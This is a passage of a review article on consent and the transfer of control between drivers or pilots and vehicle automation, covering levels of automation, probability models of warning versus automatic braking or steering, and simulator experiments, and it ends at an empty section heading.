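# Consent and Takeover in Shared Human-Machine Control of Vehicles and Aircraft

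## Ways to divide control between a person and a machine

Many cars and aircraft can now be controlled either by the person in the seat or by a computer that can brake, steer or fly without a command. Designers and regulators have to decide which of the two prevails at a given moment, and whether the person must agree before control changes hands. Earlier designers mostly fixed the division of tasks during design. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki traces the idea of moving tasks between person and computer during operation to a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. The project's researchers repeatedly found cases in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action.

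The problem has since arisen in cars, where it is harder because private drivers get little training, no refresher courses, and less time to respond. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, notes that an airliner's collision alarm sounds 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and pilots should respond within five seconds, while a collision warning in a car may leave the driver only a few seconds in all.

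### One sleeping driver, five designs

Suppose a driver falls asleep on a motorway at night. The car drifts towards the edge of its lane, and its sensors detect both the drift and the lack of steering. How the car responds depends on its design.

Warning support is the most modest design. The machine alerts the person, for example with a chime and a vibrating seat, and leaves the action to them, so the car will still leave the road if a sleeping driver doesn't wake. Warning systems can nonetheless be sophisticated. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, interrogates nearby aircraft, works out whether one of them is a threat, selects a climb or a descent and coordinates that choice with the other aircraft. It then gives the pilots the instruction, but Inagaki points out that it cannot fly the manoeuvre itself.

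A second car uses management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and may not begin until the person agrees. The dashboard displays an offer to steer to the hard shoulder and stop, and the car does nothing until the driver presses a button. This method leaves the decision entirely to the driver, so it is useless here because the driver is asleep.

A third car shows the same message with a countdown and steers to the shoulder when the countdown ends. This is management by exception, in which the machine acts on its own unless the person stops it. The car brings the sleeping driver to the shoulder alive, but it also pulls over a driver who was wide awake and missed the message while checking a mirror. For the second driver, the stop is a needless intervention, an action the machine takes when there is no danger or when the person is already dealing with it.

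Suppose a sleeping driver wakes halfway through the car's manoeuvre, confused, and pulls the wheel towards a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. One design stiffens the wheel, so the driver can still change the car's course but only by pulling hard. Another ignores the driver's steering until the manoeuvre is over. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, call the first soft protection and the second hard protection. Both are forms of action support, in which the machine itself brakes, steers or flies to avoid harm. Only soft protection gives the driver an override, a human input that cancels or overpowers the machine's control.

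How the machine's action starts and what happens to the driver's input afterwards are separate design choices. The chime, the question and the countdown are different ways to start the action, while the wheel that stiffens and the wheel that stops responding treat the driver's input differently. A car could ask before taking over and then ignore the driver's steering, or it could take over without asking but let the driver override it with light pressure on the wheel.

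### Where consent changes on the scale of automation

The usual vocabulary for dividing control between a person and a machine comes from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated vehicles with mechanical arms and laid out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

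Only a few of the ten levels, those in the middle, have much to do with consent. The table lists these in Sheridan's shortened 1992 wording, along with level 6.5, which Inagaki and two colleagues added in 1997.

| Level | What the computer does | Effect of a sleeping driver's silence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "suggests one" action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Nothing happens |
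| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The action starts when the time runs out |
| 6.5 | "executes automatically upon telling the human what it is going to do" | The action starts at once |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" | The action has already started |

Level 5 is management by consent, in which the machine acts only if the person approves. Level 6 is the clearest case of management by exception, because the machine goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action. Inagaki's group intended level 6.5 for emergencies that leave no time for a veto. The machine still announces its action, to prevent an automation surprise, in which the person cannot tell what the machine is doing or why.

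The short list omits some of what the original contained. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) found that the 1978 table ran to three pages, separated the human's functions from the computer's, and covered only "a single elemental decisive step". At level 6, the computer informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it". By 1992, the wording had changed to a restricted time. This change matters for consent because five seconds may be plenty for an alert driver but useless to one who is just waking up.

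Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a true ranking, since a computer that only draws up the list of options may have more power than one that picks from it. They point out that the levels assume the human starts the activity and then monitors it, which a sleeping driver does not do. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and question whether such scales are useful for design at all. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reasonably replies that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant as design guidance. They remain a convenient way to ask what counts as consent in a given system.

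The levels of the scale also have different effects when control passes from the machine to the person. Inagaki imagines a car whose lane-keeping system is set to return the steering because the driver, bored or drowsy, has not touched the wheel for some time. At level 5 the message is "Shall I let you drive yourself?", and if the driver doesn't answer, the automation keeps steering. At level 6 the message is "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds", and if the driver doesn't answer, the lane-keeping switches off and leaves the car to someone who may be asleep. Level 6's rule of acting unless vetoed, which saved the sleeping driver in the motorway example, is therefore dangerous here.

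A takeover request is a signal telling the person to resume control. UN vehicle regulations call it a transition demand, and also class some automated manoeuvres by who starts them. In the lecture slides *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving*, Inagaki (2016) words the same ten-second request at several levels, from a bare notice that the system is about to reach its limits to no message at all. The wording probably matters less than what happens if the driver doesn't respond. Some of the cars in the slides depend on a response, but a more automated one brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", typically a controlled stop, if none comes.

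### Sharing control and trading it

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses two further terms from the 1978 report to describe how a person and a machine combine their efforts. They work on the same task at the same time in shared control, and at different times in traded control. A lane-keeping system that adds a gentle torque while the driver steers is shared control. Automatic emergency braking is traded control, because the machine controls the brakes for a second or two. A warning is neither, because the driver still does all the deciding and acting.

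Inagaki's definition of sharing also includes the arrangement in which the driver steers and the computer maintains the speed. De Winter and colleagues would call that manual steering plus traded speed control. Their usage is more helpful for questions of consent, because conflict arises when two parties act on the same wheel or the same brake.

Trading of authority means that control passes from person to machine or back. It is machine-initiated when the machine determines whether and when this happens. A countdown with a cancel button is machine-initiated, even though the person can stop it. Soft protection is a hybrid, which Inagaki and Sheridan describe as machine-initiated trading combined with the driver's power to take authority back. While the wheel is stiff, the driver and the machine in effect share authority.

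Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, also distinguish authority to control from authority to change who controls. When airline pilots hand over control, one says "I take control" and the other answers "You have it". The captain may take over at any time, and so keeps the authority to change who controls even while the co-pilot is flying. A driver with a working cancel button has the same authority. Hard protection takes both kinds of authority away from the person for as long as it lasts.

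### Who has the last word

Human-centred automation, the best-known principle in the field, conflicts with machine-initiated trading of control. Inagaki quotes the principle from work by David Woods (1989) and Charles Billings (1997): "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, had already argued for it at length in a report for designers, buyers and pilots of airliners.

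*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) argues that it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for a machine they cannot overrule. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, and US regulations give the pilot in command nearly unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings also notes that computers and aircraft fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times. In 1989 alone, a DC-10 had a catastrophic engine failure at Sioux City and a Boeing 747 lost a cargo door. People can pick a signal out of noise, reason under uncertainty and improvise in situations unlike any they have experienced. Billings thought that no computer then in existence could do the same in real time.

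That last point was a judgement about the machines of 1991, and it is more dated than the rest. The argument from responsibility does not depend on technology in the same way. Billings also accepted that people fail, so one corollary in the report is that automated systems must monitor the human. But this leaves open what the machine should do if it finds the pilot unconscious.

Inagaki and Sheridan address that gap. They hold that the principle is right in some contexts and wrong in others, and they use a probability model to argue that machine-initiated trading may be indispensable for safety. They also challenge the argument from responsibility, saying that if an emergency left almost no time to react, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely for having held all the authority.

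Flemisch and colleagues propose that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than either. A driver asleep on the motorway breaks this rule, with full authority, probably full legal responsibility, and no ability. Final human authority is a good principle when the person can exercise it, but when they can't, it leaves nobody to make the final decision.

### Three ways of agreeing

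People can agree to a takeover at different times. They can consent in advance through a setting, a contract, training or the choice to operate the vehicle. An owner who switches on an emergency-stop feature in the car's menu has agreed to a manoeuvre that may happen years later, in circumstances the owner never imagined. People can also agree to a single action as it arises, as when the driver presses a button or the other pilot answers "You have it". This is the most specific kind of agreement and the first to fail in an emergency. Finally, people can agree by not cancelling, which is all that a countdown requires.

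Not cancelling is weak evidence of agreement, even from a healthy person. Inagaki notes that a driver may leave a message unanswered because they disagree with it or are drowsy. He also describes a driver speeding along a dark road who gets an obstacle alert, sees nothing ahead and suspects a false alarm. Other drivers never hear the message, are still reading it when the time runs out, or are content to let the machine proceed. A system that only checks for a button press cannot distinguish between these cases.

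Silence is even harder to interpret as consent when a pilot or driver may be incapacitated, meaning unable to perform the task for physical or mental reasons. An unconscious driver has not agreed to anything by staying silent. The car may still be right to act, but the silence is then a symptom of the emergency, and permission has to come from somewhere else, such as advance consent or the law. A system that treats silence as permission needs only one short countdown, while a system that treats it as a symptom first needs to rule out innocent explanations, using louder alarms, a tug of the brakes, or a camera on the driver's eyes.

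Movement of the controls is also ambiguous, because a slumped body can pull on a steering wheel and a limp foot can rest on the accelerator. An override that responds to any force will sometimes give control to a person who is not awake.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method settles when a machine should act without asking. Researchers can use a mathematical model to work out what follows if sensors err and drivers heed warnings at given rates, but they have to get those rates from elsewhere. Simulator experiments can supply some of them, because researchers can stage the same emergency for every participant and change only the design. But the participants know that nobody will get hurt. Jamieson and Skraaning also question how well the existing data on human performance support design decisions for complex workplaces. Surveys record what pilots and drivers believe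 they would accept, which matters because people switch off systems they dislike, but the answers are a poor guide to what the same people would do in a real emergency.

Evidence from real operation has the opposite strengths. The service record of a system fitted to many vehicles can show whether crashes became rarer, but rarely what would have happened in a particular crash without the system. A report of a single successful rescue shows that a system can work, but not how often it does. Accident investigators reconstruct second by second how the person and machine interacted, but they mostly see cases that went wrong. Regulations show what a controller is allowed to do, which can differ from what it should do. Data recorders provide the most direct evidence about consent, but even this is limited. For example, a log can show that a countdown ran for ten seconds and that nobody pressed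 cancel, but it can't show why nobody did.

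## The theoretical case for letting the machine act

Inagaki and Sheridan built their 2012 probability model to compare three ways a car's computer could respond to a driver's mistake: warn the driver, resist the driver, or act and ignore the driver. They assumed that the computer can usually, but not always, detect such mistakes. The model has fifteen short formulas, and most of its strengths and weaknesses are visible in the algebra.

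They divide control actions into those the situation requires, those it merely allows, and those it rules out. The computer either detects the action or doesn't, and two of the six resulting combinations are problems. Case α is a required action that the computer does not detect, as when the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. Case β is a detected action that the situation rules out, such as a lane change into the path of a faster car approaching from behind. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, describes the driver's behaviour as omission-like in case α and commission-like in case β. The difference matters for consent because in case α the machine does something the driver would probably have wanted done, while in case β it stops the driver from doing what they have chosen to do.

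### Braking for a driver who has not braked

The traffic situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either taking the relevant action (A) or no action (NA). Quotation marks distinguish the computer's conclusion from the true state. So $P(\text{“U”}\mid U)$ is the probability that the computer classes an unsafe situation as unsafe, and $P(\text{“U”}\mid S)$ is the probability that it classes a safe one as unsafe (a false alarm).

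In case α the computer checks the traffic first. Only if it finds danger does it check whether the driver is braking, and it gives support only if it finds both danger and no braking. Consider a driver who really is doing nothing about a real danger, the state (U, NA). Both checks have to come out right before any help arrives. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the checks fail independently of each other, so the two probabilities multiply. A warning also needs a driver who responds to it, and they write $P(IA\mid \text{warning})$ for the probability that the driver initiates an action on being warned:

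$$P_{\text{warning}}(\text{accident prevented}\mid U, NA) = P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\,P(\text{“NA”}\mid NA)\,P(IA\mid \text{warning})$$

Automatic braking does not need the driver, so the last factor drops out:

$$P_{\text{braking}}(\text{accident prevented}\mid U, NA) = P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\,P(\text{“NA”}\mid NA)$$

No probability is greater than 1, so braking prevents at least as many accidents as warning whatever numbers go in.

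The computer can also give support when the driver doesn't need it. If the driver is already braking for a real danger, the computer gives unnecessary support with probability $P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\,P(\text{“NA”}\mid A)$. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a modern car's electronics already detect when the driver presses the brake pedal, and mild, because the driver only feels slightly stronger braking than expected. If the road is clear and the driver is rightly doing nothing, the computer gives wrong support with probability $P(\text{“U”}\mid S)\,P(\text{“NA”}\mid NA)$. Both errors are exactly as likely under warning as under braking, but the consequences of wrong support differ considerably. A false warning reduces the driver's trust somewhat, whereas hard braking on a clear road may get the car hit from behind.

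The dispute exists only because computers make mistakes. If they never did, the false-alarm terms would be zero and there would be no reason to prefer a warning to automatic action.

### Stopping a lane change

In case β the checks run in the opposite order. The computer first has to work out whether the driver is about to change lanes, and then whether the lane is clear. An intention is harder to detect than a pressed pedal. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes an algorithm that counts a truck driver's glances at the side mirror over the previous ten seconds and can detect the intention a couple of seconds before the manoeuvre starts.

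In the table, $P(BO\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the driver breaks off the lane change after hearing the warning or feeling the wheel stiffen. States now list the driver first and the traffic second.

| Outcome and true state | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident prevented (A, U) | $P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\,P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\,P(BO\mid \text{warning})$ | $P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\,P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\,P(BO\mid \text{soft})$ | $P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\,P(\text{“U”}\mid U)$ |
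| Wrong support for a safe lane change (A, S) | $P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\,P(\text{“U”}\mid S)$ | same | same |
| Unnecessary support, no lane change intended, lane clear (NA, S) | $P(\text{“A”}\mid NA)\,P(\text{“U”}\mid S)$ | same | same |
| Unnecessary support, no lane change intended, car approaching (NA, U) | $P(\text{“A”}\mid NA)\,P(\text{“U”}\mid U)$ | same | same |

Hard protection ranks highest for the same algebraic reason that automatic braking did. The formulas don't establish whether soft protection is better than warning, because that depends on whether a stiff wheel stops more drivers than a chime does.

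Wrong support is again equally likely in all three designs, but its effects differ. A wrong warning is only annoying and a stiff wheel takes some extra effort to turn, but hard protection prevents the driver from changing lanes.

Drivers hear an unnecessary warning, but they don't notice unnecessary support if the wheel stiffens silently when they have no intention of turning it. The least annoying design is therefore one that doesn't signal when it is active. This makes consent difficult, since drivers can hardly agree or object to something they don't know is happening.

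### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. An encounter here means that the car is closing on another vehicle and the driver isn't braking. One encounter in 10,000 is dangerous. The computer detects danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 98% of the time, its false alarm rate is 1%, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time.

- Warning prevents 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.65, or 65%, of the accidents.
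- Automatic braking prevents 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93, or 93%.
- Either design produces about 9,999 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 98 needless interventions per 10,000 encounters.

So over 10,000 encounters, braking prevents about 0.28 more crashes than warning does, but it replaces 98 needless warnings with 98 needless brakes. Let $C$ be the harm from a crash and $D$ the extra harm from a needless brake over a needless warning. Braking is the better design only if $0.28\,C > 98\,D$, so $C$ must be at least about 350 times $D$.

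If a needless brake only jolts the people in the car, automatic braking is clearly better than a warning. But if more than about one needless brake in 350 caused a rear-end crash as bad as the one braking is meant to prevent, braking would be worse than a warning.

Writing $\pi$ for the share of encounters that are dangerous, the general condition is

$$\frac{C}{D} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{P(\text{“U”}\mid S)}{P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\,\bigl(1-P(IA\mid \text{warning})\bigr)}$$

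The 0.98 cancels out because a better check on the driver raises the rescues and the false alarms in the same proportion. The other inputs change the threshold a lot. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% lowers it to about 35. It would rise to about 1,050 if 90% of drivers responded to warnings, and to about 3,500 if only one encounter in 100,000 were dangerous. The case for letting the machine act is therefore strongest when danger is fairly common, sensors are good and people respond badly to warnings.

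This expected-value calculation follows the method of *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, and no part of it comes from the 2012 model. The method uses expected value to choose between a person and an automatic system for detecting failures. It requires the miss and false alarm rates of both, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

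### The timing dilemma

The false alarm rate also depends on when the computer decides. If it waits, it can collect more data and will be wrong less often, but the driver has less time to hear a warning, understand it and brake. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this delay hurts warnings in particular, and that the same trade-off arises in case β, where waiting makes the driver's intention clearer.

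Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short delay cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.2% but also cuts the share of drivers who respond in time from 70% to 40%. Warning then prevents only 37% of the accidents. According to the formulas, braking still prevents 93%, while needless interventions fall from 98 to about 20 and the cost threshold falls from 350 to about 35. The delay therefore improves braking even though it makes warning less effective. The formulas somewhat overstate braking's performance because they don't account for time. A real car that brakes later has less room to stop, so the 93% would fall too.

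Inagaki's 2008 paper suggests a way for the computer to brake sooner. A driver who wants to overtake keeps checking the side mirror for a gap, and so isn't paying full attention to the car in front. The computer detects these glances and readies the brakes. If the car in front keeps its speed, the system stands down without braking. If that car brakes hard, the computer can brake at once, without waiting to see whether the driver is late. Sensors in the seat can similarly show whether the driver's foot is near the brake pedal.

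The drawback is that the machine then acts on a guess about the driver's state of mind, and such guesses are unreliable. For some drivers, a drop in nose-tip temperature is a good sign of high mental workload, but the temperature also drops when a driver is tense. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) covers cars whose software can plan, converse and prepare the driver. It still lists available response time among the factors that affect a takeover, and it treats the effects of the newer capabilities on drivers' readiness and reliance as an open question.

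### How much the model proves

The independence assumption hardly matters in case α. If one check succeeds 95% of the time and the other 98%, both succeed together between 93% and 95% of the time, however their errors are related. The assumption matters more in case β. Unnecessary support in a clear lane requires two simultaneous errors, so Inagaki and Sheridan treat it as negligible. With independent error rates of 5% and 1%, it would occur once in 2,000 opportunities, but a common cause, such as a fault in a shared processor, could raise that to once in 100.

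More seriously, drivers' responses depend on the alarms they have heard before. In the worked example, only about one alarm in 106 is genuine. After a year of that, a driver will probably respond less than 70% of the time. Inagaki and Sheridan mention distrust, but their formulas use a constant response rate. Letting it fall would strengthen the case for automatic braking over warnings, at least until drivers also got tired of the needless braking and switched the system off.

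Action ranks above warning because its formula is the warning formula with one factor removed, so the ranking is less of a finding than it looks. The ranking counts only accidents prevented, and by that measure the ideal computer would class every situation as unsafe and brake whenever the driver didn't. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss the harms of needless action and say which design causes the worse ones, but they don't include those harms in the ranking. The formulas also leave out drivers who would have braked by themselves half a second later, so some of the accidents counted as prevented by the machine would have been avoided anyway.

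Regulators have also worried that drivers will pay less attention once they know the car can brake for itself. Inagaki reported in 2011 that this concern was behind a decision in Japan to implement automatic braking to reduce the damage from collisions rather than to avoid them. Inagaki distinguishes overtrust, the mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, the decision to depend on it because of that belief, and argues that overreliance on emergency braking is unlikely. Drivers rarely see the system work, gain no useful free time from the few seconds it is active, and could not correct it if it failed, so depending on it would risk their lives for no benefit.

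In the worked example, 7% of dangerous lapses end in a crash with automatic braking and 35% with a warning, so lapses would have to become about five times as common before braking lost its advantage. That seems unlikely in a car whose only automation is emergency braking. It is less clear in a car that also handles speed and steering all day, because the driver has many chances to see the automation work and to overrate it.

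### Final authority and the overridable machine

Defenders of final human authority have a good reply. Inagaki cites Billings's view that the user almost always knows more than the machine about the state of the world and what it implies. The worked example supports this view. Because real danger is so rare, the driver is right about 99 times in 100 when the computer detects danger and the driver is doing nothing. A rule that the better-informed party should prevail would therefore nearly always favour the driver.

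The rule does not account for the harm done in the hundredth case. It also treats the driver's knowledge as constant, though that knowledge is likely to be worst in the situations that call for help. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse's (1988) remark that people probably have little attention to spare for an aid when they most need it. Inagaki also thinks that Billings's claim holds better for airline pilots than for ordinary drivers, because pilots are better trained.

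The argument from responsibility is harder to answer with probabilities. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett argues that people cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, whatever else they hand over. But Pritchett also says that people are poor monitors, and that most autonomous systems can't recognise their own limits and call for help. Together, these points support giving the person real power to intervene, but not a design whose safety depends on the person using that power within seconds.

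Inagaki and Sheridan propose a compromise in which the machine acts but the person can override it, as with soft protection in case β. They suggest that the same arrangement could deal with wrong automatic braking in case α. They propose this partly because drivers in simulators accepted automatic braking more readily than a blocked lane change. In a 2008 paper, Inagaki says that giving a machine authority to act when a person is unable to raises no serious concerns, but that giving it authority to prevent people from doing what they want may be controversial.

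The compromise lets a mistaken driver override a correct machine. The cost formula gives an idea of when that risk is worth accepting. At the earlier rates, if 90% of drivers give up a lane change when they feel the wheel stiffen, hard protection beats soft protection only if the harm from a crash is at least about 1,050 times the extra harm of blocking a safe lane change instead of resisting it. Blocking a safe lane change sometimes causes a crash itself, for example when the driver is swerving around an obstacle that the sensors have missed. The case for letting a driver who is awake override the machine therefore looks strong.

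In *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems*, Muslim and Itoh (2018) build on the 2012 paper and likewise separate the machine's freedom to start an action from the human's power to override it. They also suggest that even hard protection may be compatible with human-centred automation, because the driver still controls the speed while the computer controls the steering. This is a generous reading, because a driver who wants to steer away from danger and can't does not have final authority just by being able to slow down.

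### Later work on arbitration

The 2012 model treats each emergency as a single decision to warn or act. Later theorists mostly study arbitration, the moment-by-moment adjustment of how much control the person and the machine each have. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), part of this work, redefines a level of automation as the set of actions the machine may take, which lets engineers compare levels within one formal framework.

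Control theorists have worked on the timing dilemma too. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared two safety filters, which are programs that monitor a driver's inputs and change them when necessary to prevent a failure. Both use a learned function $V(x)$ that is positive as long as the car, in state $x$, can still be kept out of trouble. A last-resort filter leaves the driver alone until $V$ reaches zero and then takes over completely. Their alternative picks the input $u$ closest to the driver's own that satisfies

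$$Q(x,u) \geq \gamma V(x)$$

where $Q(x,u)$ is the safety value after taking action $u$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the remaining margin the driver may use up in one step. A value of $\gamma$ near 1 makes the filter intervene early and gently.

Eighty-three people drove in a racing simulator with the early filter, the last-resort filter or no assistance. The early filter intervened more often than the last-resort one, during 30.3% of the session against 19.7%, but changed the driver's input less on average, by 0.184 against 0.305 on the same scale. Drivers with the early filter felt more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and were at least as safe. Their sense of control and the smoothness of their ride were statistically indistinguishable from those of unassisted drivers.

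This suggests that a machine can act both early and modestly. It doesn't settle who has authority, however, because neither filter lets the driver override it. The people who felt in control were driving a car whose computer altered their inputs almost a third of the time. A design can evidently make drivers feel more in control without giving them the final say.

Another line of work drops the assumption that people respond in a fixed way. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) prepare a set of models of a human operator, from one who ignores the robot to others who reason a few steps about what it will do. During the task, the robot compares the system's motion with each model's prediction, updates the probability of each model, and takes all of them into account when choosing its assistance. In simulation,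 this gave the robot a lower running cost than responding only to the likeliest model. The simulations used a benchmark control problem and a robot arm, not a vehicle, and the method cannot identify behaviour that none of its models covers, which might well include a sudden faint.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, come closest to a theory of consent. They treat transfers of control as a game in which the person and the computer share the same goal. While the person has control, the computer gets it only if both agree. While the computer has control, the person can try to override it and succeeds with probability $p$. Switching has a cost of $h$ for the person, for instance in attention, and $a$ for the computer. Let $\Delta$ be the expected future cost of leaving the computer in control minus that of giving the person control.

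- Handing control to the computer is worthwhile when it saves at least $h + a$.
- Attempting an override beats leaving the computer in control when $\Delta \geq h/p$.
- Attempting an override without the computer's agreement beats an agreed return of control when $\Delta \leq a/(1-p)$.

The last two conditions can both hold only if $p \geq h/(h+a)$. In the paper's numerical example, with $h = 0.35$ and $a = 0.20$, an override that works less than about 64% of the time is never the best move, so it adds no value.

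Banik and Hovakimyan also simulated three seconds of lane-keeping. The best switching policy lowered the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with leaving the computer in control throughout, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the person in control, whom they had modelled as better at correcting the car's position. They acknowledge that the shared goal is an assumption and that a real system would have to estimate $p$. A bigger limitation for case α is that the game assumes consent as a rule instead of deriving it, and that the human player always chooses the best move, which a sleeping driver can't do.

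All these schemes rely on measurements of the person, and *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) shows how a faulty machine can corrupt those measurements. Some controllers limit their assistance to keep the pilot's workload within bounds, which they calculate from the flight as it unfolds. Because the assistance has already changed that flight, the bounds drift with any fault in the assistance, and the controller keeps permitting it. Uzun and Yildiz instead calculate the bounds from a parallel model of the same aircraft with the pilot flying unassisted, and keep the real aircraft close to that model.

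Uzun and Yildiz tested the safeguard on a simulated F-16 with a mathematical model in place of a pilot, and with four faults: a drifting command, a frozen one, one with its sign reversed and one amplified 35 times. Without the safeguard, the faults increased the error in following the intended pitch by 8% to 77% compared with the pilot alone. With it, the error stayed within 14% of the pilot's own. The safeguard also limited assistance that was working properly, so that the assistance reduced the error by 13% instead of 30%. The safeguard's guarantee holds because the computer can always satisfy the limits by disengaging, which is safe only if the pilot alone can keep the aircraft stable. Uzun and Yildiz assume a well-trained pilot. That assumption fails if the pilot is unconscious, and the equivalent assumption about a driver fails for the distracted driver in case α.

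## Simulator experiments on warning, resisting and blocking drivers

The probability model includes the share of drivers who break off a lane change when the wheel stiffens, but gives no value for it. It also does not show whether people will tolerate a wheel that stops responding. Inagaki and Makoto Itoh, engineers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, studied both questions in a driving simulator. Much of the experimental evidence comes from their laboratory.

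### Blocked steering and automatic braking

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared no support, an audible warning, and a machine that acted by itself. Both kinds of support prevented accidents. Drivers' acceptance depended on the situation, and they accepted machine-initiated action as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, give the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

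Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove a moving-base simulator at about 80 km/h round a motorway circuit with two lanes in each direction. A voice gave them a single-digit sum every three seconds to reduce their awareness of the traffic. Lane closures forced vehicles to merge. In one scenario, the driver's own lane closed just as a faster car entered the blind spot from behind, and each driver met this hazard twice under each condition. Drivers crashed in 13 of 20 encounters without support, one of 20 with the warning, and three of 20 with hard protection, which cancelled their steering and kept the car in its lane.

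In another scenario, the passing lane closed and a fast car cut in ahead of the driver and braked hard. Drivers crashed in seven of 20 encounters without support, in two with a warning and in none with automatic braking.

The drivers then rated each system's effectiveness and acceptability on a ten-point scale. They rated blocked steering about as effective as the warning but significantly less acceptable. Their ratings of automatic braking and the warning did not differ on either measure. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was preferable for the lane change and automatic action for the braking.

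This fits the distinction between acting for a driver and overruling one. Steering interventions may also be harder to understand. Ito (2019), in *Information Sharing to Improve Understanding of Proactive Steering Intervention for Elderly Drivers*, describes them as more complex than braking interventions, both visually and in how the vehicle behaves. A driver in the lane-change scenario turned the wheel, felt the car carry on towards a closed lane, and could not see why.

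Everyone drove without support first, so they had already practised the hazards by the time the machine helped them, and this practice probably explains some of the fall from 13 crashes. The difference between one crash and three is too small to rank the two designs. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain the three crashes, which a machine that detects every danger and cancels the steering in time should have prevented.

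### A wheel that only resists

In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) replaced hard protection with soft protection, which made the steering wheel slightly harder to turn when a lane change looked dangerous. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports the number of crashes in four situations.

| What the driver could see | No support | Warning | Soft protection |
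|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the other car was in the blind spot | 10/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| The other car, with difficulty | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| One car in the mirror, with another in the blind spot | 1/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| A distant car in the mirror, with another in the blind spot | 7/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 |

The warning and soft protection both clearly helped. The evidence that soft protection works better than a warning comes from the top row, where there were four crashes in ten runs with a warning and none in ten with soft protection. That difference could easily be chance. Across all four situations, there were four crashes with a warning and two with soft protection.

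Four drivers heard a warning, could see no car, and changed lanes anyway. Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed with soft protection thought the system was resisting because of the car in the mirror, not the one in the blind spot. A driver who makes that mistake uses the override as its designers intended, but an override gives drivers an informed choice only if they know what the system has detected. Itoh proposes showing the driver which vehicle the system is responding to, for instance with a side mirror that swivels to bring it into view. When Itoh's colleagues tried such a mirror, drivers got better at recognising a vehicle in the blind spot.

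### Why the later results look different

Itoh and Inagaki then compared a warning, soft protection and hard protection in a single experiment on collisions with a car in the blind spot. Their 2012 paper, *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, reported that hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection and that drivers found it as acceptable as the other two designs. In 2014 they reported much the same result in English, adding that the number of collisions was nearly the same with soft protection as with a warning. They concluded that the principle of final human authority can be violated in some contexts.

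The collision results conflict less than they seem to. The 2008 experiment did not establish that soft protection works better than a warning, so a later finding of no difference is not very surprising. The acceptance results do disagree, and the hidden car can't explain why, because the drivers who disliked blocked steering in the earlier work also had a car in their blind spot.

How well the blocking worked may be a better explanation. In the earlier experiment, blocking prevented no more crashes than a warning did, so drivers gave up control of the steering for no added safety. In the later one, it was the most effective design. The early participants also compared blocking only with a warning, whereas the later comparison included a steering wheel that resisted the driver, which may have made blocking seem less extreme.

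Surprise could also affect acceptance. Inagaki and Itoh classed the early system as level 7, which acts and then informs the driver. To make it more acceptable, they recommended either soft protection or an announcement at the moment of action (level 6.5). Finally, a small experiment may find no significant difference in ratings even when people prefer one design. The 2012 and 2014 results are good evidence that drivers can accept hard protection, but weaker evidence that they will accept it as readily as the alternatives.

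### What happens when the machine is wrong

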